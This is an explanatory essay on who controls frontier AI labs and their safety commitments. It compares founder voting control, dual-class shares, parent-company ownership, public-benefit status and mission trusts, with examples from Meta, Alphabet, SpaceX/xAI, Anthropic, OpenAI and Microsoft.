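# Founder control and parent-company control as safeguards in frontier AI development

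## Who can change a lab's safety commitments

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Most of them have made safety commitments, which are promises to limit, test, delay or refuse something for the sake of safety. For example, a company might promise not to release a new model until its staff have tested whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Such a promise is durable if the company still keeps it when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, or when new people take charge.

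Whether a safety commitment survives depends a good deal on who controls the lab. Some labs are under founder control, meaning the founders hold enough votes that other shareholders cannot outvote them. Others are subsidiaries, controlled by a parent company or nonprofit. A parent can also leave some power with an independent subsidiary board, whose members it cannot freely appoint, remove or overrule on stated matters. Each arrangement has defenders who see it as a safeguard.

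Control inside the company matters this much because outsiders have so little of it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, classes the labs' voluntary commitments as self-governance, yet includes them in a comparison of governance systems because they are the mechanism in actual operation for the most capable AI. At most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

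People inside a lab can usually change its safety commitments easily, because most of them are company policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main document on when a model needs stronger safeguards, allows the company to amend it. OpenAI's equivalent states that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both examples come from *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment fund Variant. The essay also explains that a board acting alone can rewrite a policy, a mission statement or a side letter, but not the company's charter (the certificate of incorporation).

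### The chain of control

Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint the chief executive, and executives set policy. Meta follows this pattern. In its proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before a vote, Meta (2026) nominated twelve directors to serve until the next annual meeting and noted that its executives serve at the board's discretion.

Whoever can elect and remove a majority of a company's directors controls the company and has the final say over its safety commitments. If an executive wants to keep a safety test that the board wants to drop, the board can dismiss the executive. If the board wants to keep the test but the shareholders do not, the shareholders can elect other directors at the next meeting. A controller can influence the safety policy without ever reading it, as long as the people who write it know that the controller can replace them.

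### How a minority of the shares can carry a majority of the votes

When every share carries one vote, controlling a company takes just over half the shares. Under a dual-class structure, some shares carry more votes than others with the same claim on profits, so a holder can have control with half the shares or fewer. These structures have become common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

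The usual ratio is ten votes to one. Let a founder hold a fraction *x* of the company's equity, all of it in ten-vote shares, while everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder's part of the vote is then

10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*) = 10*x* / (1 + 9*x*).

This is more than one half when 20*x* > 1 + 9*x*, which means *x* > 1/11, or about 9.1%. For example, in a company with eleven shares, one ten-vote share ties with the ten ordinary shares, so the founder needs more than one share in eleven for a majority. With *k* votes per founder share, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1), which is one half when *k* is 1.

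Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta fits the formula closely. The shareholder proposal *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, on the website of the institutional investor network PRI, puts his economic stake at roughly 13% and his voting power at 61%. For a 13% stake, the formula gives voting power of 60%.

Control of Alphabet, Google's parent, is less clear-cut because two founders share it and other people also hold ten-vote shares. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Larry Page had 27.4% of the votes in April 2026 and Sergey Brin had 25.3%. Together they held about 748 million of the 6.66 billion voting shares, or 11.2%, which gave them 52.7% of the votes. The formula gives 56% because it doesn't count the ten-vote shares that other people hold. Neither founder controls Alphabet alone, so if the two disagreed, the other shareholders would decide between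 them.

Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. If half of a company's equity has no votes, a founder with ten-vote shares needs only one eleventh of the other half, about 4.5% of the whole. By issuing non-voting shares, a growing company can raise money or pay its staff in stock for years without weakening the founder's control.

Some charters attach control directly to a class of shares. At SpaceX, which acquired the AI lab xAI in February 2026, holders of the ten-vote shares also elect a majority of the board as a separate class, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its public share offering. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

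### Parents, reserved powers and mission guardians

A parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares elects all of its directors. Variant notes that Google owns every share of DeepMind and has every vote. Control over a DeepMind safety policy therefore runs from Alphabet's shareholders through Alphabet's board and Google's executives to the lab, and people at each level above the lab can overrule it. A nonprofit parent has no shareholders, so control starts with its own board.

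One way to interrupt the chain is a reserved power, a decision that a charter or contract gives to one body and that others may not make without it. It might cover the sale of the company, the choice of certain directors, or the release of a model above some level of risk. If the wording gives the body only a right to be consulted, a board can listen to it and then go ahead anyway. Variant recommends attaching the power to its own class of stock, because under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies incorporate, a company cannot amend away the rights of a class unless that class agrees.

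The holder of such a power may be a mission guardian, a person or body with authority to put the company's mission above its investors' interests. The main example among the labs is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees now elect a majority of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares whose only important right is to elect some of the directors, in numbers that grow over time.

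Electing directors takes effect more slowly than blocking a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity to prevent or interrupt an action while doing so can still change the outcome. A guardian who can only choose directors may not meet that test, because by the time the guardian replaces a reckless board, a dangerous model might already be in wide use. Even unused, the power may influence directors, since they may behave differently if they expect to lose their seats.

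The legal scholar Gad Weiss doubts that guardians do much good in practice. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss gives two reasons a company might neglect safety. Its managers may put other aims first, which is a conflict problem, or fail to notice a danger, which is a competence problem. Guardians with no financial stake help with the conflict problem, but they may be worse than the founders at noticing dangers because they know less about the product.

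These devices produce quite different answers to the question of who elects the board.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | All shareholders vote each year; Mark Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes decides the result | Meta; PRI |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, who controls both the separate vote for a majority of the board and the general vote for the rest | SpaceX |
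| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | All holders of voting shares; Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a majority if they vote together | Alphabet |
| OpenAI | Its nonprofit parent | Variant, not a filing |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders' 50.1% decides the other seats | Anthropic |
| Microsoft | All shareholders, with one vote per share and no majority holder | General knowledge, not a filing |

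Microsoft is the only one of the six without a controller. The Trust, not the founders, controls Anthropic, in the sense that it can elect and remove most of the board. That holds only while the Trust keeps its powers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

### Why a public benefit corporation's duty binds weakly

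Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's for-profit arm has been one since October 2025. The directors of such a company must balance profit, a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's stated benefit is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Even if this amounts to a legal duty to keep safety promises, hardly anyone can enforce it in practice.

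Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty in Delaware. According to Variant, they need a 2% stake or, once the stock trades on an exchange, a holding worth $2 million. The second threshold is low enough for any large pension fund to meet. At the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic estimated in its November prospectus, fewer than 29,000 shares would have been enough. Motive is a harder problem, because investors bear the cost when a company delays a product. The public, which the mission is meant to serve, has no standing to sue. An investor who won would get an order for the company to change course, but no money.

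Directors also keep wide discretion. A Delaware court asks whether the board considered the public benefit, not whether it gave that benefit the right weight. Unless a director has a conflict of interest, failing to balance the public benefit against other interests does not count as bad faith. A board would probably meet its duty if it spent an hour discussing the long-term benefit of humanity and then voted to release a model after half the promised testing, on the ground that a responsible lab must keep up with less responsible ones.

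Vague missions are harder to enforce. The egg company Vital Farms lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits, and it is hard to think of a fact that would prove a breach. A charter could require a specific safety test before any release, and a court could check whether the company had done it, but most missions are not that specific. Variant reports that no court has held a company to its public-benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first public-benefit statute.

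The controller can often remove the duty altogether, because by default shareholders can drop the public-benefit status by a simple majority. A 2024 study by the law professor Jens Dammann, cited by Variant, examined all nineteen public benefit corporations then trading on American markets. Only four required a larger majority to weaken the mission.

The form permits directors to put safety first, though sources disagree about whether they needed that permission. Variant thinks they did, and cites a 2010 case in which a Delaware court struck down a defence that Craigslist's founders had set up against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the site's culture. Weiss considers the worry overstated, since directors of an ordinary corporation may already put safety first if they can plausibly call it good for long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. The two positions are closer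 than they look, because Craigslist's founders lost for defending a culture at the shareholders' expense, while a lab's directors can nearly always say that a catastrophe would be bad for business. Meta's or Alphabet's board could therefore lawfully keep most of the safety commitments that Anthropic's board could, and the boards differ mainly in who elects them.

### Three threats to a commitment

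Suppose a lab has promised not to release any model that fails a certain test. Its newest model has failed, and a rival is already selling something similar. The lab could drop the promise because investors want it to, because whoever controls the lab changes their mind, or because someone else takes control.

Founder control protects well against pressure from investors, who can complain or sell their shares but cannot vote in directors who would release the model. A parent that owns all of a lab also keeps outside investors away from the lab's board, but the parent's own investors may also want the model released. Public-benefit status helps a little, because it gives directors a defense if a shareholder sues over lost profit.

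Investors can also influence a lab informally, without using votes. Weiss stresses that whoever supplies the money, computing power or knowledge a startup needs can influence it without a board seat, and that even a well-meaning guardian may give in if the company would otherwise fail. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. A founder with commitments that large has to keep investors willing to fund the company, and pressure from them may then appear as a change in the founder's own opinion.

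Founder control does not protect a safety commitment if the founder has a change of mind, because the votes that protect the founder from investors also prevent anyone from enforcing the commitment. A founder may sincerely conclude that waiting is pointless once a rival has released a similar model. A parent company can restrain a lab's founder who goes back on a promise, but the parent is then the controller, and nobody below it can stop it from doing the same. Reserved powers address this threat if they are held by an independent subsidiary board or a mission guardian, provided that the controller can neither remove those people nor rewrite their powers. However, the controller is sometimes right to change course, because the test was a bad one or the danger turned out to be small, and a guardian who cannot be overruled may wrongly block the change.

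Safety commitments are also at risk when whoever controls the lab is replaced. A founder with a majority of the votes is safe from a hostile takeover but can still die, retire or sell, and the next holder of those votes has not made the founder's promises. A parent company can appoint a new chief executive with other priorities, or sell the lab. A guardian whose powers are in the charter keeps them through all of these changes. But individual guardians leave too, so how well they protect the commitment eventually depends on who chose their successors.

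## The case for founder control

Safety work costs an AI lab money in the short term. Tests take up staff and computing power, and customers may go to a rival while a finished model is being tested. Shareholders typically own small stakes in many companies and want a return on each, so they press for an early release. A founder who cares about the lab's mission and has enough votes to overrule them can refuse. On this view, the founder's extra votes protect the public as well as the founder.

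Larry Page made the case for founder control in 2004, before the frontier AI labs existed, in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, which he wrote for himself and Sergey Brin when Google went public. Page complained that outside pressure tempts companies to give up long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations, and that some manipulate their results to do so. Google would give no earnings forecasts and would plan around scenarios three to five years ahead. To protect this approach, Google would sell the public shares with one vote each, while insiders kept shares with ten. Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would start with 37.6% of the votes, and the executives and directors as a group with 61.4%. Page told new investors that they would have little influence over strategy.

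Page cited The New York Times, The Washington Post and Dow Jones as precedents because they had similar share structures. Media observers credited those structures with letting the companies concentrate on serious news while quarterly earnings went up and down. Page argued that Google, too, had "a responsibility to the world" because society needs free and unbiased access to information, and that the two classes of shares would help it meet that responsibility. Under the heading "Don't be evil", he wrote that Google would do better in the long term by doing good things for the world, "even if we forgo some short term gains".

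The argument about serious news extends easily to a safety commitment. But Page expected good conduct to be profitable, and wrote that meeting Google's responsibility to the world would make its shares more valuable. He did not ask investors to accept a permanent loss for the public's sake. A lab that spends three extra months on tests may earn the money back if customers trust it more. It probably won't earn back what it gives up by never releasing a profitable model that endangers people who aren't its customers, and Page's letter does not commit Google's founders to that sacrifice.

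### Why a founder might need control

Investors may get in a founder's way even when both want the company to make as much money as possible. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, law professors Goshen and Hamdani (2016) use this idea to explain why founders hold controlling stakes, which are expensive because they tie up so much of a founder's wealth in one company. The usual explanation is that controllers get their money back at the other shareholders' expense, for instance through excessive pay. Goshen and Hamdani propose that many founders instead want control because they have a plan that outsiders might stop halfway.

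They call the founder's belief in such a plan an idiosyncratic vision. If a product is late, investors can't tell whether the founder is incompetent, lazy or unlucky. Even if they knew everything the founder knows, they might disagree about whether to continue. If investors hold the votes, they will sometimes shut down a project that would have succeeded.

Henry Ford lost two companies before he insisted on control of his third, the Ford Motor Company. The investors in the first wanted to sell cars immediately, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and they eventually shut the company down. The investors in the second replaced him, renamed the company Cadillac and produced the car he had designed. Goshen and Hamdani point out that Cadillac was a success too, so the story explains why founders value control without showing that founders are right. Google's founders gave Android as a similar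 example when they defended their share structure again in the *2011 Founders' Letter*. Goshen and Hamdani report that the first Android phone took more than three years to ship, and the software took another three to catch on.

Part of this theory applies well to safety. Outsiders cannot easily check a founder's judgment that a model is dangerous, and some of the evidence may be too sensitive to publish. To them, a delay for safety can look just like a delay caused by bad engineering. However, Goshen and Hamdani use "vision" to mean a belief in above-market profits, which all shareholders will share in proportion to their stakes. A founder who gives up profit to protect strangers is not pursuing a vision in this sense, and investors may find it hard to tell this apart from any other way of spending their money on the founder's personal aims.

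Agency costs are the losses investors suffer when the people in charge manage badly or serve themselves. Goshen and Hamdani consider these costs high in dual-class companies. They prefer a controller who owns a large share of the equity, since that person bears more of the loss from each mistake and has less to gain by taking from other investors.

A small stake has an advantage for safety, because a founder bears the cost of a delay only in proportion to their equity. With a 13% stake, roughly Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta, a founder would lose $1.3 billion from a delay that cost the company $10 billion, and the other shareholders would lose $8.7 billion. Extra votes let a founder keep control with a small stake, which reduces the founder's share of the cost whether they act on principle or out of vanity, rivalry or a mistaken theory.

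### Do investors push labs away from safety?

Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, give an example from AI of founders using their voting control to resist investor pressure. They write that Wall Street analysts pressed Alphabet for years to cut its spending on "science projects" such as DeepMind and the self-driving car company Waymo, but the founders had secure voting control and kept funding them for a decade. The example fits the case for founder control, though Sonnenfeld and Tian, who work on leadership and governance at Yale, tell it briefly in an opinion article and don't identify the analysts.

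But the research the founders protected helped put Alphabet at the front of the AI race. Sonnenfeld and Tian also list AI among the industries that suit dual-class shares, because it requires years of heavy spending on chips and data centers. So a founder who doesn't have to listen to investors can build faster as well as hold back, and Alphabet is an example of building faster.

Researchers disagree about how short-sighted stock markets are, and Goshen and Hamdani cite work on both sides. Some investors may be more cautious than the founder. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would suffer if one lab caused a catastrophe, and might accept a lower profit from that lab to avoid it. If the founder wanted to release a risky model anyway, the founder's extra votes would be enough to overrule the fund.

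Extra votes also don't protect a founder against pressure from the suppliers and staff a lab depends on. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recommends that labs trying to preserve a mission worry about everyone who receives equity, including staff. A researcher whose savings are mostly in the company's stock has a reason to want the next model released soon. If enough of these researchers threaten to leave for a rival, they can pressure the founder to release it, however many votes the founder holds.

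### Founder kings

Even if investors are the main threat and the founder can hold them off, the public still relies on the founder's values being sound at the start and staying sound for decades. Caring about safety isn't enough, since a founder may sincerely believe that the safest course is to reach powerful AI before anyone else. The founder's views may also change after they become one of the richest people in the world, with rivals close behind. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, observe that any arrangement that protects visionaries who are right will also protect those who are wrong.

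The nonprofit Open MIC, which campaigns for shareholder oversight of technology companies, thinks founder control is too risky. Its *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026), published in May shortly before SpaceX went public, opposes leaving AI to "founder kings" who answer to neither investors nor the public. Open MIC cites social media, where it blames founders' protection from investors for unchecked decisions that contributed to real-world harms and poor financial returns. It wants investors to act before the AI companies list their shares, while the terms are still negotiable and investors have the most leverage.

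SpaceX is the main example of founder control. Under its registration statement, Elon Musk can lose his posts as chief executive, chairman or director only by a vote of the shares that carry ten votes each, and he controls that vote (Fortune, 2026). Open MIC asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic would adopt the same arrangement. Anthropic's founders have since taken a majority of the general vote, although a separate trust elects most of the directors.

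Open MIC's financial complaint has some support. MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026) reports weaker average returns at companies with unequal voting rights, though returns varied widely. But Adams and Ferreira consider the academic evidence on value inconclusive. The claim about social harm is harder to establish from social media alone. Twitter also drew years of complaints about abuse and misinformation when it had a single class of shares, before Musk bought it.

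If shareholders got their votes back, as Open MIC proposes, they could use them to demand more safety or more profit. Founders defend their control by arguing that shareholders would demand profit. The proposal works only if enough large investors care about harm to people outside the company, or expect that harm to cost them money.

Sonnenfeld and Tian's July article replies to critics of dual-class shares in general. When millions of people each own a few shares, they argue, nobody watches the hired managers, who can run the company for their own benefit. In their view, a controller solves this problem because he or she has the power to watch the managers and a reputation at stake. Sonnenfeld and Tian also reject sunset clauses, which end the extra votes after a fixed number of years. They argue that a ten-year clause might have stripped Warren Buffett of control of Berkshire Hathaway in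 1975. They add that more than half of the ten best-performing dual-class companies of the past two decades have had controllers for over twenty years. But a list of the best performers leaves out the founders who stayed too long and did badly.

They admit failures. Sumner Redstone would not give up control of Viacom when he was old and infirm, and Conrad Black treated the newspaper company Hollinger's money as his own. They answer that bad companies come in every form, and cite the collapses of Enron, Lehman Brothers, FTX and Theranos, almost all of which were single-class or private. But FTX and Theranos weaken their case, because the founders, Sam Bankman-Fried and Elizabeth Holmes, each had voting control.

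Sonnenfeld and Tian conclude that investors should judge each founder individually instead of applying a rule. This is reasonable advice for investors, who can decline to buy the shares or sell them later. It is less useful to the people a dangerous model might harm, who had no chance to judge the founder and have no shares to sell.

### Musk and the robot army

Musk has made a version of the founder's argument at Tesla, which has only one class of shares. In July 2025, he told investors that his 13% stake left him exposed to activist shareholders who might oust him (Fortune, 2025). He had previously written that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes.

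By October the argument was about Optimus, a humanoid robot that Tesla was developing. Musk asked what would happen if he built an "enormous robot army" and investors then removed him. According to The Autopian, he wanted "a strong influence" over the army, but not control. Adams and Ferreira quote him blaming ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise large investors on how to vote. Musk was asking shareholders to approve a pay deal that would raise his stake in Tesla to about a quarter if the company met certain targets, including delivering a million of the robots.

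As a safety argument, the claim is that some technology is too dangerous to pass to whomever the shareholders happen to choose, but the same danger is a reason not to leave it with one person for life. The pay deal was also poorly suited to reassuring people worried about robots, because delivering more of them would help Musk gain votes whether or not they were safe.

Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) quotes Musk asking for enough votes to have influence, but not so many "that I can't be fired if I go insane". A quarter of Tesla's votes would meet that standard, because the other shareholders could still outvote him. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, he has more than 80% of the votes, so the other shareholders can't outvote him.

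### The dispute at OpenAI

Eight years earlier, Musk had named 25% as his minimum when he and his co-founders argued over who would control OpenAI. They had started it as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2017 they expected to need billions of dollars of computing power to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human ability across most tasks, so they began to negotiate the terms of a for-profit company.

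The emails became public during Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which reached a verdict in 2026. OpenAI (2024) published a selection in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* and, as the defendant, had a strong incentive to choose emails that helped it. The central email also appears in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, wrote in September 2017 that Musk seemed immovable on holding 50 to 60% of the equity. He also wanted to be chief executive. About a week later Musk proposed a board on which he would have the right to appoint four directors, and three more seats would go to Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but this would "change quickly" as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would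 give him 25% of the votes. The four founders together would have seven votes, and Musk wrote that if everyone else on the board opposed them, "we should probably lose".

Musk's voting rule made that promise weaker than it sounds. Any new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so two objectors on the first board of seven could have blocked an appointment. Musk would have chosen four of the seven. If his appointees were loyal, he could have kept his initial control for as long as he liked.

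Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, but on September 20 they wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want such control, but he had also said that he needed to be chief executive, despite hating the job, so that everyone would know who was in charge. They took this as a sign that he would keep control when the time came to give it up. This is a problem for founder control in general, because the founders who bargain hardest for control may be the least safe people to give it to.

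Their second argument did not depend on Musk's character. OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and they and Musk already worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. They argued that it made no sense to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to" when other structures were possible. Musk had said that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once OpenAI was on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual, so their leaving would no longer stop anything.

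Sutskever and Brockman, two of the few people who could have restrained Musk, also admitted in the email that they had not pushed back on control earlier because they were thinking about their own equity and what it might be worth in two or three years. Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk wanted full control because he had suffered from not having it before. When the conversation turned to succession, he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. This is OpenAI's account of a private conversation, but if it's accurate, the co-founders had to consider trusting Musk's children, who were still minors, as well as Musk.

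After the talks failed, Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Tesla, which he led, would have become OpenAI's parent company, and OpenAI would have had a budget of a billion dollars immediately and more later. In January 2018 he warned that OpenAI was otherwise on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

The others didn't want to merge with Tesla either. In notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla", and Sutskever worried about getting locked into Tesla's needs. In their September email, the two had already objected to a smaller plan, for Tesla to buy the chip company Cerebras on OpenAI's behalf. They wrote that Tesla had a duty to maximize its shareholders' returns, while OpenAI had a different mission. That objection seems even stronger if Tesla would own the lab itself. However, OpenAI's own explanation for turning down the merger is that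 the team did not want to work at Tesla.

Brockman and Sutskever had personal as well as principled reasons for rejecting control by one founder and ownership by one commercial parent. Brockman wrote of Musk in his notes that "the true answer is that we want him out", and the pair's first choice was a for-profit company with an "appropriate control structure", presumably one that left them with more say. Musk left in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit company that capped its investors' returns, and placed it under the control of the original nonprofit.

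## The case for oversight by a parent company

DeepMind's founders sold their London lab to Google in 2014 for a reported $650 million, before most of OpenAI's founders turned down Tesla as a parent. Defenders of such a sale argue that a rich parent spares a lab from having to sell its models early, and that the parent can step in if the lab's leaders become reckless. If a founder holds a majority of the votes, nobody above them can step in.

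### What a parent can offer

According to a biography by Sebastian Mallaby, discussed in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis knew when he sold the company to Google that the AI race would depend on who could afford it. Google's money then let DeepMind's scientists do basic research without worrying much about revenue. When Axios asked Hassabis at Davos whether he felt pressure to make money through things like ads, he said "we don't feel any immediate pressure" to make knee-jerk decisions. OpenAI, which projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, was testing ads at the time.

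DeepMind's main customer is its owner. DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement covering 2024, describes the company's business as research and development for other Alphabet companies. If a model fails a safety test, a lab like this can spend three more months fixing it and still pay its staff, as long as the parent is willing to wait.

A large parent already has lawyers, auditors and security engineers whom a startup would have to hire. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses of AI between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release. These totals don't show how often a reviewer stopped anything. Security staff may matter more for frontier models, because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. Companies that run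 large cloud services already defend their data centers against skilled attackers.

A parent company has other businesses to lose if its lab causes a disaster. Suppose a model from an independent lab worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage. The lab's owners can lose only $50 billion, so they have little financial reason to prevent the rest. If the lab belonged to a company with a search engine and a cloud business, customers and regulators might punish the whole group. The law weakens this incentive, because a parent is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts and could leave the victims to sue a company that can't pay. Google would find it hard to avoid liability this way for Gemini, its main family of AI models, because it sells the models itself under its own name.

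Finally, a parent can replace a lab chief who takes too many risks. Alphabet changed DeepMind's leadership in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

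Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over his operational duties to focus on the big picture, according to eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026). Constantin describes two competing explanations for why he stepped back in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026). Google's next flagship model was months late at the time, so if Alphabet did force Hassabis to step back, it probably wanted the lab to go faster. His case is therefore poor evidence that parent companies remove lab chiefs for being reckless.

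### Whose interests a subsidiary's directors serve

A parent that owns all of a Delaware subsidiary's shares can usually replace the directors by signing a written consent, without giving a reason or holding a meeting.

A wholly owned subsidiary also has no separate interests for its directors to defend against the parent. The leading case is *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1988. Panhandle, a pipeline company, owned all of Anadarko, a gas producer. Shortly before Panhandle distributed Anadarko's shares to its own shareholders, Anadarko's board approved changes in Panhandle's favor to contracts between the two companies. Once independent, Anadarko sued. The court held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders, and that Anadarko's directors had owed no duty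 to its prospective shareholders.

For an AI lab, this rule helps safety when the parent is more cautious than the lab. If the lab's directors want to release a model that has failed a test, the parent can stop them, and they can't object that the delay would hurt the lab. But they also can't refuse a release the parent wants on the ground that it would hurt the lab. They may still refuse to break the law, and a charter can give them other duties or protect them from removal. Without such a provision, the lab's board carries out the parent's lawful decisions.

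DeepMind's main company is English, so *Anadarko* does not bind its directors. English law requires them to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while having regard to employees, the community and others. When a parent is the only shareholder, the result is much the same as under *Anadarko*. DeepMind's board would also struggle to act alone, because other Alphabet companies employ all of DeepMind's staff. In their statement, DeepMind's directors say that management reports to Alphabet's board on research collaborations and compliance, and that the directors receive the same information.

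### The parent's duty to monitor

Since the parent's directors have the final say, it matters whether the law requires them to watch for danger. Delaware's rule comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a healthcare company that had paid roughly $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Judge William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings serious problems to their attention. He also thought a claim that directors had failed in this duty might be the hardest kind in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

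The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed directors' duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach it if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. The plaintiff has to show bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court applied this test to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The court let the claim go ahead because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream. Two years later a lower Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. By the same reasoning, the directors of a frontier lab's parent company would be exposed to a similar claim if they had no way of hearing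 about dangerous models.

Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, but courts dismiss most such claims at an early stage, and plaintiffs almost never win a judgment at trial. A board that receives regular reports and discusses them has usually met the duty, even if it then makes a terrible decision. Only shareholders can sue, and because they sue on the company's behalf, any damages go to the company, not to the people it harmed.

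The duty also works better against illegal conduct than against conduct that is dangerous but lawful. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because misjudging a business risk is different from overlooking a crime. A court might view a decision to release a risky but lawful model the same way. Newer laws narrow this gap. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a board that knowingly let its company ignore the framework would be tolerating illegal conduct.

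Even an unlikely lawsuit can change how a parent company operates. In 2025 Alphabet settled shareholder claims over its antitrust troubles by agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a board committee for risk and compliance. Delaware case law applies directly to Alphabet. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, where courts often look to Delaware for guidance.

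### Who can stop a release at Alphabet and Microsoft

Both companies have written procedures for dangerous models. Alphabet's are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, and its *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI. The framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. One covers models that would help people with limited resources carry out a biological or chemical attack. Before releasing a model that has reached such a level, Google's staff must prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

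Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers models the company develops itself. Staff rate each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and add safeguards until the rating is low or medium. They then write a recommendation arguing that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk and that Microsoft can release it securely.

| | Alphabet | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
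| Who approves a release | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Whom they answer to | The lab's management, which reports to Sundar Pichai, and above him Alphabet's board | Microsoft's board |
| What the parent's directors do | Some sit on the AGI Futures Council, which gives advice | General oversight, supported by internal audit |
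| What happens if safeguards are inadequate | No release, but development can continue if security is adequate | Development and release both pause |
| Who reviews changes to the framework | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | The Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton |

At Alphabet, a body inside the lab approves releases. The AGI Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, but it can only make recommendations. Alphabet's directors could still stop a release because Pichai answers to them, though they would first have to hear about the problem and decide to intervene. Alphabet's written procedure therefore provides less review by the parent company than the general argument for parent oversight suggests.

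It is also unclear who makes the final decision to release the most dangerous models. Under Google's framework, an "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before release. The framework doesn't identify this body, which is presumably the Launch Review forum. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

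Microsoft gives the decision to senior executives outside the development team, which is closer to what defenders of parent oversight have in mind. Its promise to pause development is also stronger than Google's. However, the executives may delegate the decision. Microsoft also has not yet set thresholds for two of the five dangers it tracks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model, so staff can't easily tell when a model has become too dangerous in either respect.

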